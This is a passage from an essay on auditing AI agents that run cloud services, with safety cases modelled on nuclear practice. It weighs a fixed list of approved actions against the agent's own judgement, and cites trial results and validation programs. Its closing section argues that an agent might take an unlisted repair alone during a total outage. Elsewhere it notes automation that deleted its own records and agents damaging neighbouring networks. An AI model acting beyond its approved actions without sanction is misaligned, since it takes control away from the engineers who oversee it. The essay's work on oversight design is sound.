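**Agents vary between runs.** *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the random element in agents makes some failures inevitable. A relay is much easier to credit in a safety case because it does the same thing every time. But safety cases also credit reactor crews, whose responses vary, after trials with several crews. The audit also relies on fixed programs for the most important protection, and these work the same way whatever the agent proposes. They strongly support the claim that the agent will not overload a site. They give less support to the claim that it will rescue users within 15 minutes, because a capacity check cannot make the agent act. A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup, since copies of one model may share a blind spot. A simple alarm that pages an engineer if errors continue for eight minutes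 would be better.

**Models and systems change every week.** A nuclear company may spend months on a change that a software team would make in an afternoon. However, computers can rerun most of this audit automatically. Three hundred trials of 10 minutes each take 50 hours one after another, or an hour on 50 copies of the service. At four real incidents a week, collecting 300 would take about a year and a half, and the agent would have changed many times by then. Automatic tests check only what somebody has already thought to check, so a person needs to think through any new kind of automation.

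**Software has no settled physical model.** This objection is right about bugs but goes too far for overload. Engineers can calculate how fast a tank empties from well-established physics, but no comparable law predicts what a faulty release will do. The USENIX article adds that diagrams of how data flows through large systems are almost always incomplete or out of date. In an overload, however, requests arrive, wait and leave at rates that engineers can measure. With Alvaro and colleagues' models, engineers can find within milliseconds which settings risk a lasting overload, while a load test can take a day or more to set up and run. Alvaro and colleagues found that modelling three or fewer servers was enough to reproduce many real problems. The models need calibration against simulations and leave out much of the detail, so an auditor can use them to find the dangerous states but should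 confirm the limits with a load test.

**Many services have no safety case.** This is the most practical objection, since an auditor cannot check a runbook against a document that doesn't exist. The team can write a short one, using one sentence per action to state what it should achieve, under which conditions and how soon. The traffic agent's would fit on a page. But no regulator would insist on the work or challenge the answers. The effort should depend on the stakes. A photo-sharing site might reasonably stop after adding a capacity check, while a service that routes emergency calls should complete the whole audit.

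### Fixed actions or the agent's judgement

The strongest reason for a fixed list of approved actions is that engineers can audit it. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes agents that can choose only from seven kinds of recovery action, and a separate program validates each action before it happens. According to the paper, this design does not require anyone to trust the agent. That is true only if the validation accounts for the state of the service and other actions in progress. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes the dangerous failure as a wrong change at the wrong time.

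The argument for letting an agent use judgement is that some failures are ones nobody foresaw. When Amazon's automation deleted its own address records, engineers had to correct them by hand, which a list of permitted actions would probably not include. Reactor crews have also saved the situation by departing from a procedure, as when all eight crews in Roth and colleagues' study skipped the step that would have cut off feedwater. An agent that can choose only from a list would have to stop and call somebody, and during a total outage every minute of waiting does harm.

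The test results support letting an agent choose among approved actions more than letting it invent new ones. In Cai and colleagues' trials, an AI model that chose from a list did better than both a fixed runbook and a model acting freely. Agents have also been weakest on unfamiliar failures, where freedom would be most valuable. In Clark and colleagues' tests, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 61 per cent of runs on problems taken from older benchmarks, but in 28 per cent of runs on new kinds of failure. For Codex, another coding agent, the rate fell from 58 to 15 per cent. These tests used models from early 2026, and newer ones are better at repairs, so the gap may have narrowed.

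*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a pilot study of agents that configure networks, found that higher-level commands made the agents more reliable. The commands did not change how often agents damaged their neighbours' networks, because the network's isolation already prevented that damage. The study ran only 4 to 20 trials in each condition, so its evidence is weak, but it suggests that limits on what an action can reach may matter more than the wording of the list.

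The traffic agent should have wide freedom to investigate and a short list of actions it can take alone. When nothing on the list fits, it should propose a new action to an engineer, with its evidence and a dry run. If the new action works, the team can audit it and add it to the list. An agent might reasonably try an unlisted repair alone when the service is completely down and nobody answers the page, if the repair cannot touch stored data or affect a second site. The company should decide in advance whether to allow this, and test it, because an agent in the middle of an outage is badly placed to judge how much freedom it should have.
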